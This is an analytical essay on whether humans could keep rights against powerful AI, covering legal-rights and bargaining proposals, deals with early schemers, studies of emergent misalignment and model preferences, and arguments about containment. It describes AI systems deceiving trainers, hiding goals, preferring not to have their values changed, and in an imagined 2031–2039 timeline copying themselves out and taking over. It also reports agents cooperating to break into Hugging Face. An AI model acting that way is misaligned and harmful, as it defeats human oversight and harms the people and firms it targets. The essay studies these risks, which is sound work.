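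Salib and Goldstein argue that for contracts with humans to work, AI systems would also need property rights and the right to sue under tort law if someone injured them or damaged their property. Without property rights, an owner could confiscate whatever an AI earned. If an AI could not sue, humans could threaten to destroy it unless it accepted their terms, and its contracts would be closer to extortion. Companies already have contract, property and tort rights. Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems rights to privacy, to improve themselves or to make copies of themselves, because these could upset the balance of power.

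In their model, each side gains 3 from every exchange. After 1,667 exchanges, each has gained 5,001, slightly more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking, and the trade can continue. A contract benefits both sides, so both have a reason to keep the system going, whereas a right not to be shut down benefits the AI but leaves the humans worse off.

A legal system that let AIs sue and own property would also give humans rights against them. If a hospital agreed to trade computing time for a vaccine, either party could sue the other for failing to deliver. Fines could deter an AI that owned property, because it would have something to lose.

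The model ignores impatience. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed, but that isn't always true. Suppose the AI values each exchange slightly less than the one before, by a constant factor *d*. Its total gain from trading forever is then:

3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3 ÷ (1 − *d*)

This exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. If the AI makes one exchange a day, it must discount the future by less than about 20% a year, which is not very demanding. If it makes one a month, the limit is about 0.7% a year, and many investors discount the future by more than that. Peace therefore depends on how quickly the gains from trade add up relative to the gain from attacking.

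Even a patient AI might attack if it expected humans to attack first. The revised game has two stable outcomes, peace and war, and each side wants to do whatever the other does. Salib and Goldstein argue that passing a law to give AI systems rights would help, because it would publicly signal that humans intended to trade.

They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence among humans. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. This is real evidence, but Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 despite being major trading partners. And none of these groups could copy its workers overnight or expect to soon have no use for the other, as advanced AI systems might.

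### Barnett's case for freedom

Barnett makes a similar case in *Consider granting AIs freedom*. He expects AI systems with their own goals to appear before any of them can take over the world. Since humans could modify them or shut them down, they would try to escape or to persuade people to free them. Tightening control alone would give them a reason to hide their goals, and they would have less reason to do so if the law let them pursue those goals openly.

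Barnett gives the example of an AI of roughly human ability that wants paperclips. If it steals them, it risks prison or deactivation, which would leave it with no paperclips. If it can own property, it can earn money and buy them. Barnett adds that humans would lose little if the AI turned out to be aligned, because it could give its earnings to them. He would combine these freedoms with some controls.

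One commenter on Barnett's post compares this to giving burglars money so that they don't need to sneak in at night. Whatever the law allows, an AI may want something it forbids. An AI can get more paperclips if it can own property, but it might get even more if it could also start a pandemic. The commenter argues that human societies work partly because nearly everyone wants to fit in, and an AI may not want to.

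Barnett replies that people with different goals usually manage to cooperate. He cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argued in 1995 that wars between rational states result from failures of bargaining, since both sides could avoid the cost of fighting by agreeing on the likely result in advance. The commenter answers with a hypothetical AI that could double its wealth by secretly releasing a virus that kills certain people, with a 40% chance of being caught. The AI could instead bargain by demanding the money in return for not releasing the virus. People might pay, but the AI could ask for more money five minutes later.

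I think Barnett is right that freedom would remove some of an AI's motives for deception, and the commenter is right that some would remain. They disagree mostly about how often an AI could gain by secretly breaking the law. An AI is less likely to be caught as its abilities grow, so legal freedom alone becomes a weaker protection.

### Deals with early systems

A more limited proposal is for developers to make deals with particular AI systems. The post *Making deals with early schemers* (June 2025) considers systems that secretly have their own goals but are too weak to have much chance of taking over. Developers could offer such a system something it wants in exchange for admitting its goals or working honestly on safety. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (March 2026) argues for giving AI systems what they want when that is easy to do.

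An early system might accept a small offer because its alternatives are poor. Suppose it has a 1% chance of taking over, and otherwise its developers will replace it with a system that has different goals. If it values resources linearly, it should accept a guaranteed 2% of the world's future resources. But if it thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance that humans will keep their promise, they would have to promise it more than 10%. Humans would therefore benefit greatly from a reputation for keeping promises to machines.

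A promise by an AI system to respect human rights after AI systems have taken over would benefit humans only when they could no longer enforce it. The system that made the promise may no longer exist by then, and its successors may not keep it. A confession or a piece of research, by contrast, is useful as soon as the AI delivers it, although humans still have to check that it is honest. Early deals are therefore better suited to obtaining help with alignment, which might later produce systems that respect human rights, than to obtaining the rights themselves.

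### Law among the machines

Humans might be safer if AI systems needed law for dealing with one another. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Prefer Law to Values* that people worry too much about whether future machines will share their values. If you had to retire to a foreign country, you would care less about its inhabitants' opinions than about whether they would respect your property. Hanson thinks humans will be like retirees once machines are vastly more capable, with few useful skills. But if the machines keep the peace with humans under the same law they use among themselves, humans could live comfortably on what they own. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he replies to Chalmers that trade, contracts, law and treaties already let people live in peace with strangers.

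*Might law save us from uncaring AI* explains how this could work even if the machines did not care about humans. In a large group where nobody is stronger than all the others combined, the members can agree to side with whoever is being robbed. Anyone who wants to rob the weak must then persuade a majority to join in, and risks punishment if somebody reports the plan. Members also have to consider that a majority that robs one minority may later rob another that includes them.

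This is the best argument that humans could keep rights without being useful, but it only works if there are many AI systems of comparable strength. A single AI stronger than everyone else combined would have a majority without allies.

It also depends on the machines believing that robbing humans would endanger other machines. The same essay warns that a clear line between humans and machines would weaken this belief, because everyone could see where the robbery would stop. It therefore recommends a world with many kinds of machines and human-machine mixtures, all under one law. Human law is a discouraging example. For centuries farmers have had reliable property rights against one another while slaughtering cows, and nobody thinks that killing a cow endangers the farmer next door.

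Advanced AI systems might also need law less than people do. According to the notice for a 2024 University of Oxford lecture, *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene*, rules help humans because humans have limited memories, play favourites and find it hard to coordinate in large numbers. Machines without these limits would have less reason to value the rule of law. They might settle each dispute separately, leaving no general rule to protect humans.

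### When humans have nothing to offer

The main objection to all these proposals is that humans will eventually lose their leverage. Leverage can come from the power to do harm or from the ability to be useful, and humans may lose one before the other.

Salib and Goldstein illustrate the first with a war that destroys 20% of all resources and that each side has a 50% chance of winning. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both do better with a peaceful split that gives each more than 40%. If the AI instead had a 99% chance of winning, it could expect 79.2% from fighting, so it would still do better by letting humans keep up to 20.8%. But if the war would destroy only 0.1% of resources, the most it would let them keep falls to about 1.1%. People who are almost certain to lose may still be able to bargain, as long as defeating them is destructive. Salib and Goldstein mention that humans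 could deliberately increase the damage with a system that destroyed valuable resources if an AI took over. An AI that could win with certainty and without damage would have no reason to offer anything.

The argument that humans would be useful to AI systems relies on comparative advantage, the principle that a party can gain from trade even if it is worse at everything. In one example, Alice is a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty needs an hour and charges $300. Alice hires Betty because doing the return herself would use up $500 worth of her time. A superintelligence searching for prime numbers might likewise pay humans to maintain its computers, so it could use all its computing power on primes. The more valuable its own work became, the more it could gain by hiring people for the rest.

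Both parties can gain from trade under comparative advantage, but the weaker one may still not earn enough to live on. A human worker's body uses 100 watts, or 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day. If crops store 1% of the sunlight that falls on them as food, feeding the worker for a day takes 240 kilowatt-hours of sunlight. Solar panels that turned 20% of the same sunlight into electricity would produce 48 kilowatt-hours. If a robot could do the worker's daily work with five kilowatt-hours, the land that feeds one worker could power more than nine robots.

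An AI that wanted land or energy would therefore do better to replace her, even though she would work for just enough to live on. Salib and Goldstein accept this, and say that trade can last only while the AI is short of something humans consume little of, such as computer chips. They think a powerful AI might end the energy shortage, for instance by building fusion reactors, and keep paying people to work so that it could save its chips. That is possible, but the robots that replace human workers may need few chips, and the AI could use the extra energy for something else.

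Humans could also live on rent if they owned the land. But they would then depend on the AI respecting their property, and their usefulness to the AI was supposed to secure that respect. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* considers a case with one powerful AI and one human, in which the AI gains by taking the human's property if it is worth more than the effort of stealing it plus whatever the human would have produced with it.

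Peace could also end early if both sides knew when human labour would become worthless. Humans would expect an attack then and have a reason to attack sooner. The AI would expect that and have a reason to attack sooner still. Salib and Goldstein note that their peaceful outcome therefore requires a game with no fixed last round. Uncertainty about the date would make early attacks less likely. Salib and Goldstein write that "we are dead either way" if an AI has nothing to fear or gain from humans, and they do not claim that rights would restrain it.

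Humans could lose their leverage even if nobody attacked. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems replace people in these roles, firms and states will have less reason to serve them. Each replacement may make sense for whoever makes it, and competitors who refuse will fall behind. People might then lose control of all these institutions, and eventually the ability to meet their own basic needs.

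Oil-rich states offer a partial test. The Gulf monarchies do not depend much on taxing their citizens, and give them generous benefits but little political power. Norway was already a democracy when it found its large oil reserves, and it has remained one. This suggests that rights can outlast the conditions that produced them, though Norway still needs Norwegians to run its courts, army and oil platforms. A state that could replace them with machines would depend on them much less.

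### Votes, treaties and cattle

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that European elites gave poorer men the vote to avoid revolution. The rich could have promised to share their wealth, but the poor had no reason to believe they would keep paying once the threat of revolt passed. Giving them the vote was a more credible concession because it gave them lasting power over taxes. Earl Grey, the prime minister behind Britain's Reform Act of 1832, said he aimed to prevent the need for revolution.

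The argument is a reason for humans to use their leverage to build lasting institutions while they still have it. But the British workers who got the vote remained numerous and necessary. If the rich had been able to replace them with obedient machines, including in the army, the rich could have taken the vote back.

The treaties between the United States and Native American nations show what can happen when one side loses its leverage. Some of the early treaties were with nations that could threaten the frontier or side with Britain. The government broke many of them as its power grew, and in 1903, in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock*, the Supreme Court held that Congress could override a treaty without the other nation's consent. But the treaties kept some legal force. In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), the same court held that land promised to the Creek Nation in the nineteenth century was still a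 reservation for the purposes of federal criminal law, even though the Creeks could not have forced the United States to keep its promise.

Other groups have gained protection without any leverage. In 1822 the British Parliament made it a crime to treat cattle cruelly, although cattle posed no threat of revolt and their owners could already make full use of them. Many countries have since passed stronger laws. These laws are a counterexample to the claim that the strong never protect those who cannot bargain.

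However, this protection has mostly required little sacrifice from humans. Salib and Goldstein point out that factory farming is still legal and common, and that many consumers will pay little to prevent animals from suffering. The cattle also had human allies, who could vote, write to newspapers and sit in Parliament. Humans without leverage would need allies among the AI systems that were strong enough to restrain the others.

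## What present AI systems show about how they treat humans

If humans lost their leverage over AI systems, they would need those systems to favour them for some other reason. No existing system can decide what rights humanity has, but researchers can test how existing systems weigh people against machines. Nearly all the tests use large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

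### Emergent misalignment

Developers often fine-tune a finished model, meaning they train it further on a narrow subject. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write computer code with security holes. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including the claim that AIs should rule humans. Other researchers have since produced this effect, called emergent misalignment, by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial tips, and even unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

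A common explanation is that the model acquires an evil persona and answers everything in character. An experiment described in a survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), provides some evidence for this. A model's activity at any moment is a long list of numbers, and researchers can add a fixed pattern to it or take one away. In the experiment, researchers found one such pattern in a misaligned model. When they added it to the normal version, up to half of that version's answers became misaligned, and when they removed it from the misaligned version, the misalignment went away.

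Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the persona explanation. Before fine-tuning, they gave the models 822 prompts that people had typed into a chatbot and measured how far the activity each prompt caused was from the average for the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, they had another model score the answers for evil from 0 to 100. Prompts closer to the fine-tuning data tended to get more evil answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.73, against −0.07 for the models without the fine-tuning. When the team kept the content but changed the format, for example by rewriting medical advice as computer code, the rate of misaligned answers fell by about half. The patterns of activity also differed between datasets. When the team removed the insecure-code pattern from a model trained on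 bad medical advice, the model got worse.

The study used fairly small models, and its scores for evil correlated only moderately (about 0.6) with a human's scores. But it makes the persona explanation look too simple, at least for some kinds of data.

On either explanation, the remark about AIs ruling humans is evidence that a model's good behaviour towards people is fragile, though it is poor evidence of what GPT-4o would have done before fine-tuning. Christiano's hope that AI systems would care slightly about humans is based partly on companies training them to be kind. Betley's team discovered by accident that narrow training can undo that kindness, so a developer could presumably undo it by accident too.

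The two explanations differ on how easily testers would notice the bad behavior. A model with an evil persona would behave badly on most subjects, so testers should soon catch it. If Li and colleagues are right, a model could be considerate on nearly every subject but vicious on a few close to the bad data, and testers who asked about other things would miss it. The effects of good training might also weaken on subjects far from the training data, though the study did not test this. If so, good training might not protect humans after a takeover, which would be unlike anything in that data.

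### Exchange rates between lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure what models value without special fine-tuning. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked 23 models to choose between two at a time. They allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer and presented each pair in both orders.

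The researchers then looked for a set of scores that would explain the choices. In their statistical model, each outcome *x* has an average score *μ* and some random variation *σ*, and the chance of choosing *x* over *y* is:

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) ÷ √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²))

Φ is the standard cumulative bell-curve function, which turns a difference of 0 into a 50% chance and a difference of 1 into about 84%. If a model chose at random, or preferred parrots to money, money to medicine and medicine to parrots, no scores would fit its choices well. The scores fitted better for more capable models. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples formed a cycle like this.

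The researchers used scores for different numbers of lives to calculate exchange rates. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They also implied that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans. The model's answers to direct questions might contradict all of this.

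The size of such a rate also depends on the researchers' assumption that the score for saving *N* lives fits a curve of the form *a* ln *N* + *b*. If *a* is the same for two countries, their exchange rate is *e* raised to the power of the difference in *b* divided by *a*. A difference of 2.3 gives a rate of ten to one if *a* is 1, but a hundred to one if *a* is 0.5. A model whose scores barely rise between saving ten people and saving a thousand will therefore seem to have an extreme bias, even if it only mildly prefers one country. The ten-to-one figure is evidence of a preference, but it may exaggerate its strength.

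Other results are more encouraging. Larger models were more strongly opposed to outcomes that gave an AI coercive power, though a few capable models were exceptions. But larger models also disliked outcomes in which their own values changed, as Bostrom's argument about goal preservation would predict. Mazeika and colleagues add that this does not show present models actively resist such changes. They also propose changing models' preferences directly, and found that training a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly reduced its political bias.

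### The same question in a school essay

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) repeated part of this work, but had models make each choice while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. They compared the results with those from the bare question and found that adding a task mattered a great deal. Five models each made 122,500 choices among 50 outcomes.

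The general ranking hardly changed between tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96, but the exchange rates changed a lot. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was 3.68 times. The dollar value of a human life could nearly double from one task to another. The bare question gave the most unusual rankings of any setting except Reddit, so it was not a neutral baseline.

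When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. When it was writing a video script, it did so for two regions, and in the other settings for none. This ranking is hard to interpret, because someone who feared that AI systems would rewrite themselves and escape control might also want to prevent self-modification to protect humans. But a fixed preference for machines over people, or for people over machines, should not change with the writing task.

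The study cannot show whether a task changes the model's preferences or only its guess about what the user wants. A journalist who also writes angry posts for a client, for example, may word things differently even though his views haven't changed. In either case, an AI that put human lives first in a laboratory test might not do so when used in a government ministry.

*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) tested how models make trade-offs involving things that should matter to a machine if anything does: shutdown, deletion, human oversight, limits on their abilities and leisure time. Only 5 of 48 combinations showed meaningfully coherent preferences, and 26 showed no detectable trade-off. This does not necessarily contradict Mazeika's team, because ranking outcomes is easier than deciding how much of one to give up for another. But people who fear that present models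 would sacrifice humans to avoid shutdown assume that the models have a fairly stable wish to avoid it, which this study mostly did not find.

### Whether the preferences affect conduct

A model could rank outcomes coherently and never act on that ranking. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first worked out how each model ranked outcomes such as saving lives in various countries, and could predict its other choices with 94% accuracy. They then asked it to write an essay, a grant abstract, a report on a technical failure or a translation. If its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, sometimes one near the top of its ranking and sometimes one near the bottom.

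Other models judged the work without knowing about the prize. In 8,400 comparisons, excluding ties, work done for an outcome the model preferred won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models doing the work were capable of better. Their work won 76.8% of the time when the instructions stressed the importance of trying hard, and 61.2% when the instructions called the model "world-class" instead of "skilled."

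The result may reflect a kind of professionalism, since an honest translator would do the same work whichever charity received the money. The models may also have doubted that the sponsor was real. But their work got worse when success would fund something plainly harmful, winning only 40.5% of the time against work with no prize attached. Zhou and Ackerman had picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to oppose. It seems that deliberate training affected the quality of the models' work, but an accidental preference for one nationality did not.

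This is mildly reassuring about GPT-4o's ten-to-one rate, but less so about any accidental preference that favours humans, which could be just as shallow. Essays are also only one kind of conduct, and Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences did influence their advice about donations and the requests they refused. An AI that people consulted about everything could do a lot of harm to those it ranked low just by giving advice.

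### Machine prose and human names

Even without ranking anyone's life, AI systems might also disadvantage people by favoring machines over them. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had models choose between a human's description and a model's description of each of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 89% of the time, while human judges chose them 36% of the time. The gap was smaller for papers (78% against 61%) and films (70% against 58%). Models and humans chose film summaries by the older GPT-3.5 about equally often.

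Laurito and colleagues suggest that people who cannot afford a good model to write for them might lose sales and jobs to people who can. If AI agents did most of the buying and selling, humans could gradually drop out of the economy, even if no AI system disliked them. Jan Kulveit, a member of the team, describes a similar process in his work on gradual disempowerment.

The human baseline is weak because only 13 people took part, six for each type of item, and all were research assistants rather than real shoppers or scientists. The models also date from 2023 and 2024. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) recomputed the results from the published data, nearly 22,000 valid choices, and found that the main result held. He also tested whether each model preferred its own writing to that of other models. On average, a model chose its own text only 1.9 percentage points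 more often than expected without such a preference, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The models seem to share a preference for machine-written text rather than each favouring its own.

Hiring may be different. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, by Xu, Li and Jiang, examines employers who use models to screen résumés that applicants wrote with models. According to its abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025), models preferred résumés they had written to those written by humans or other models, even when the content was equally good. The bias ranged from 68% to 88% and was particularly large against human writers.

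None of these experiments told the models who had written each text. When models are told, their preference can reverse. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells one story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They paired 30 of Queneau's versions with versions by GPT-4 and asked 556 people and 13 models which matched the style better. Without labels, the models chose GPT-4's version 49.4% of the time. They chose it 29.8% of the time with correct labels and 64.1% with the labels swapped. Swapping the labels therefore shifted the models' choices by 34.3 percentage points towards the version labelled human, compared with 13.7 points for people. Calling the machine author "an award-winning AI" made little difference. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), a smaller test with three models as judges, also found that texts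 scored higher under human names than under model names.

Haverals and Martin think the models absorbed a human prejudice against machine art and exaggerated it. This fits a wider pattern of models repeating opinions common in their training data, some of which favor machines. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) found that 11 models overrated AI as a career. The models' salary estimates were about 10% higher for jobs with AI-related titles than for otherwise identical jobs.

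Present models therefore show little sign of loyalty to machines as a group. This slightly supports the hope that law among machines might protect humans, which depends on machines not treating themselves and people as separate groups. The models' shared taste in prose could still exclude people from the economy, but it would be a poor basis for machines to conspire against them.

### Models in the stronger position

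In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the split. The second player has no leverage, so the game is a small version of Hume's case of the weaker creatures.

Researchers have given this game to models. Some of the prompts in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) tell the model that it is "generous" or "egoistic" and ask it to divide $100 with "another player". A generous division would not show that the model cares about humans, because the other player could be a machine. *Evidence of behavior consistent with self-interest and altruism* (2023) is better suited to the question because each model played with three other AI systems, the human experimenter and a charity, so the experiment could separate kindness to people from kindness in general. But in such games a model has power only over the money, and the experimenter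 can still switch it off.

Models also increasingly give orders to other models. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports how five recent models treated other AI agents in seven settings. In some of these, the model supervised the other agents or ran experiments on them. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the most consideration. It was the most likely to support a subordinate agent that expressed distress and to give the agents in its experiments a way to leave. These subordinates posed little threat to anyone, so their treatment is some evidence that a model can be considerate even when no bargain requires it.

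It is less clear whether that is good for humans. A model that is kind to agents below it might also be kind to people in that position. But it might side with other agents against people. According to the study, misaligned AI systems could be more likely to cooperate with each other if AI systems show each other consideration.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for computer security skills cooperated to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* cites the incident as a sign that dangerous cooperation among agents is no longer hypothetical, but says it is unclear whether these agents cooperated out of any concern for one another.

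The break-in is more informative than a questionnaire because the victim was real. But it does not show the agents' motive. They could have wanted to hurt the company, or they could have given its interests no weight. Breaking into a company's computers is also much less serious than killing its staff, and the agents were working on a hacking test, which may have made hacking seem appropriate.

### Tests and power

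Good behaviour in an experiment is weaker evidence than bad behaviour, because a model might recognise the experiment. Suppose one model in five would mistreat people once it had power, and the rest would always treat them well. If a model of the first kind recognises every test, it will pass them all, so after a thousand clean tests the chance that a given model is of that kind is still one in five. But if it fails to recognise one test in a hundred, and misbehaves each time, its chance of passing a thousand independent tests is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.004%. A clean record would then almost rule out that the model is of the first kind. The strength of this evidence therefore depends mostly on how well the tests are disguised.

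Disguising a test as real use does not show how a model would treat people if it had power over them. A model that would turn on people only if it were nearly certain to win has no reason to misbehave today, while people still hold power, whether or not it is being tested. Testers could try to persuade a model that it had already won, but a model able to take over the world might be hard to fool about whether it had.

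Power could also improve an AI's conduct. In Salib and Goldstein's model, an AI attacks partly because it expects humans to attack first, and an AI that humans could no longer threaten would lack that reason. Greenblatt's worry about fighting during a takeover also applies to systems still weak enough to lose. An AI that lied and fought while people could switch it off might leave them alone once they no longer could, if it cared about them even slightly.

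## What it means to say that humans cannot control AI

A government that could not contain a superintelligence might find it fairly easy to stop a company from building one. People who say that humans cannot control AI may therefore be right that humans could not contain a superintelligence, but wrong if they also mean that humans could not prevent its development.

In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the "control problem" can mean staying in control of a superintelligent system or, more widely, alignment. For questions about rights, it helps to divide control into five abilities:

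- Building: people decide whether anybody makes the system.
- Shaping: developers choose the system's goals and get it to adopt them in training.
- Constraining: people limit what the system can do while it runs, for example by keeping it off the internet.
- Bargaining: people have enough leverage to obtain concessions from it.
- Recovering: people who have lost control get it back, by switching the system off or replacing it.

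*On Controllability of AI* reports general agreement that constraints are at best a temporary measure against a superintelligence. It adds that developers probably have to shape a system's motives while designing it, because they could not do so after releasing it.

People could lose these abilities years apart. In one imaginary sequence:

- 2031: Companies in four countries have the chips and the knowledge to build a superintelligence, so no single government can prevent it.
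- 2032: One company's system learns to show its trainers what they want to see. Further training no longer changes its goals.
- 2033: The system copies itself onto computers that its developers don't know about, and they can no longer limit what it does.
- 2035: The system takes over the defence of the data centres it runs on. Until then, governments could have shut them all down at enormous cost.
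- 2039: Robots run the power stations and chip factories. The system no longer needs human workers, and people lose their last leverage.

In 2034, it would be only partly true that humans had lost control. They would have lost control over building, shaping and constraining AI, but would still be able to bargain and recover. Humans could lose these forms of control in a different order, and a treaty might restore control over building. But the ability to bargain should usually last at least as long as the ability to recover, because people who can still shut a system down can threaten to do it.

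The gaps could also be much shorter. If a system went from human ability to far beyond it within a week, then in that week people might lose every kind of control except control over building.

### An asteroid, a child and a constitution

An asteroid heading for Earth is beyond most of these kinds of control. Unlike a superintelligence, it can arrive without anybody building it. It also has no goals to shape, and nobody can bargain with it. People can only push it, and the earlier they start, the smaller the push they need. If we ignore the complications of real orbits, changing its speed by one centimetre per second moves it about 6,300 km in twenty years, roughly the radius of the Earth, but only about 320 km in one year. An astronomer who says a year before the impact that nobody can stop the asteroid may be right, even if people could have stopped it nineteen years earlier.

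Parents have several kinds of control over a child. They usually decide whether to have one, and while she is small they can shape her character and keep her from leaving the house. By the time she is thirty they can no longer do either, though they may still have some influence if they help with her rent. If she becomes much richer and stronger than they are, how she treats them in their old age will depend mostly on what kind of person they raised. However, parents have a large advantage over AI developers, because nearly all children are born with some capacity for affection.

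After they die, the people who wrote a constitution cannot constrain their successors, bargain with them or take power back, but their successors may have reasons to keep the rules they wrote. Under the United States Constitution, no state may lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent, and every state still has that vote more than two centuries later. Germany's Weimar constitution of 1919 lasted less than fourteen years before parliament passed a law allowing Hitler's cabinet to depart from it. The American founders clearly influenced today's Senate, though they do not control it. The designers of a superintelligence might similarly influence how it treats humans without being able to enforce that treatment.

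### Yampolskiy's perpetual safety machine

Roman Yampolskiy has made the most general case that humans could not keep control. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of opinions about AI risk, reconstructs an argument he gave in a podcast. It runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems will keep improving and eventually modify themselves, and some people will try to misuse them.
2. An existential catastrophe leaves no second chance.
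3. So to guarantee safety, somebody would have to write the most complex software ever and keep it free of bugs for a hundred years or more.
4. Nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely.
5. Mathematical proofs about software can approach certainty but never reach it, especially if a system can modify itself and store parts of its code elsewhere.
6. So permanent control of a superintelligence is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine.

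This is a good argument against anyone who guarantees safety, but it gives much less reason to expect a disaster. Step 3 assumes that any bug could be fatal, whereas most bugs in existing software are merely annoying. And people can be fairly safe without a guarantee. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of failing catastrophically each year. Its chance of getting through a century is 0.99^100, or about 37%. But if its developers halve the risk every year, the chance that it never fails is about 98%. Yampolskiy could reply that the risk will rise as systems become more capable. If so, the chance of avoiding failure might be very small, but that is a forecast about engineering. A century without a catastrophe would not violate the laws of physics, as perpetual motion would.

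In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy also argues that people cannot have both complete control and complete safety, so humanity is "either protected or respected, but not both". His example is a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops immediately in the middle of the highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and drives the passenger to the gym because it predicts that a workout would be beneficial.

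To show that explicit control is impossible, he imagines ordering an AI to disobey. Obeying that order would mean disobeying it, so the AI fails to follow it whatever it does. This proves that no machine can obey every conceivable order. Soldiers can't either, and armies still function. The car could ask the passenger what he meant.

Yampolskiy argues that delegated control puts the AI in charge. He says an adviser with the same values as ours would not be very useful, and one with different values would have to impose them on us or replace us. But an accountant can share her client's wish to pay less tax and still be useful, because she knows more about tax law. A superintelligence could likewise share people's goals and know better how to reach them.

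Yampolskiy also uses a theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, which says that any regulator that is as successful and simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. People cannot model a mind far beyond their own, so he thinks they could not regulate one. But they may not need to model all of it. To keep a tiger in its enclosure, a zookeeper has to know how high it can jump, but not what it is thinking. A superintelligence, however, might find a way out that nobody had thought of.

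In the journal version of *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) claims only that people cannot *fully* control advanced AI. He accepts that they might trade some of a system's capability for some control, and that such a system could be very beneficial with only limited risk. In a Daily Philosophy interview, *Roman Yampolskiy on the dangers of AI*, he doubts that this would work for long, and says that courts and democracy would "fail miserably" against a machine that does not die and that nobody can punish. He still recommends slowing down to buy time. This is consistent with his denial that people could constrain a superintelligence indefinitely, because slowing down only requires them to control when they build one.

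### The argument from the halting problem

Computer scientists have also tried to prove mathematically that containment is impossible. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) starts from the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a program will stop or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method can do this for every program. Roughly, if such a method existed, somebody could write a program that used it to predict its own behaviour and then did the opposite.

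The proof about superintelligence has six steps:

1. Suppose there were a checker that could take any program, with any input, and always determine correctly whether running it would harm humans.
2. Take any program *T* that has no contact with the outside world, so that *T* itself harms nobody.
3. Write a new program that runs *T* and then, if *T* ever stops, does something that harms humans.
4. The new program harms humans if *T* stops, and otherwise harms nobody.
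5. The checker could therefore determine whether *T* stops, whatever program *T* is. It would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.
6. So there can be no such checker.

For example, *T* might go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have suspected since the eighteenth century that there is no such number, but nobody has proved it. The checker would have to solve this problem to determine whether the new program is harmful.

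Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligence could run any program on any input, and that at least one action available to it harms humans. They call a machine containable if some strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem in every case, because such an algorithm would have to include a checker that always determines whether a program will cause harm, which is impossible.

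The last part of that definition excludes a cautious checker that blocks every program it is unsure about. Such a checker could stop all harmful programs, but it would also stop many harmless ones. Without knowing whether *T* stops, an engineer can still refuse to run a program that contains an instruction to harm people.

Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate checks are possible, with an error rate that could be as small as anyone likes but not zero. In the 2016 preprint of *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, they say that nobody can prove that opening an app on a phone will not start a nuclear war, yet people still use their phones. They were not sure the same confidence would be justified with a superintelligence.

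### Every program and one program

The standard reply is *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. It points out that the proof rules out a method that works for every program, while engineers only need to understand the program they are building. If a program prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops, anyone can predict what it will do. Similarly, no method can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

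CSER also questions the assumption that a superintelligence would run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program, but people choose what to calculate for a reason, and developers could design an AI to do the same. CSER adds that an AI's behaviour might still be unpredictable in practice because its program is so complex.

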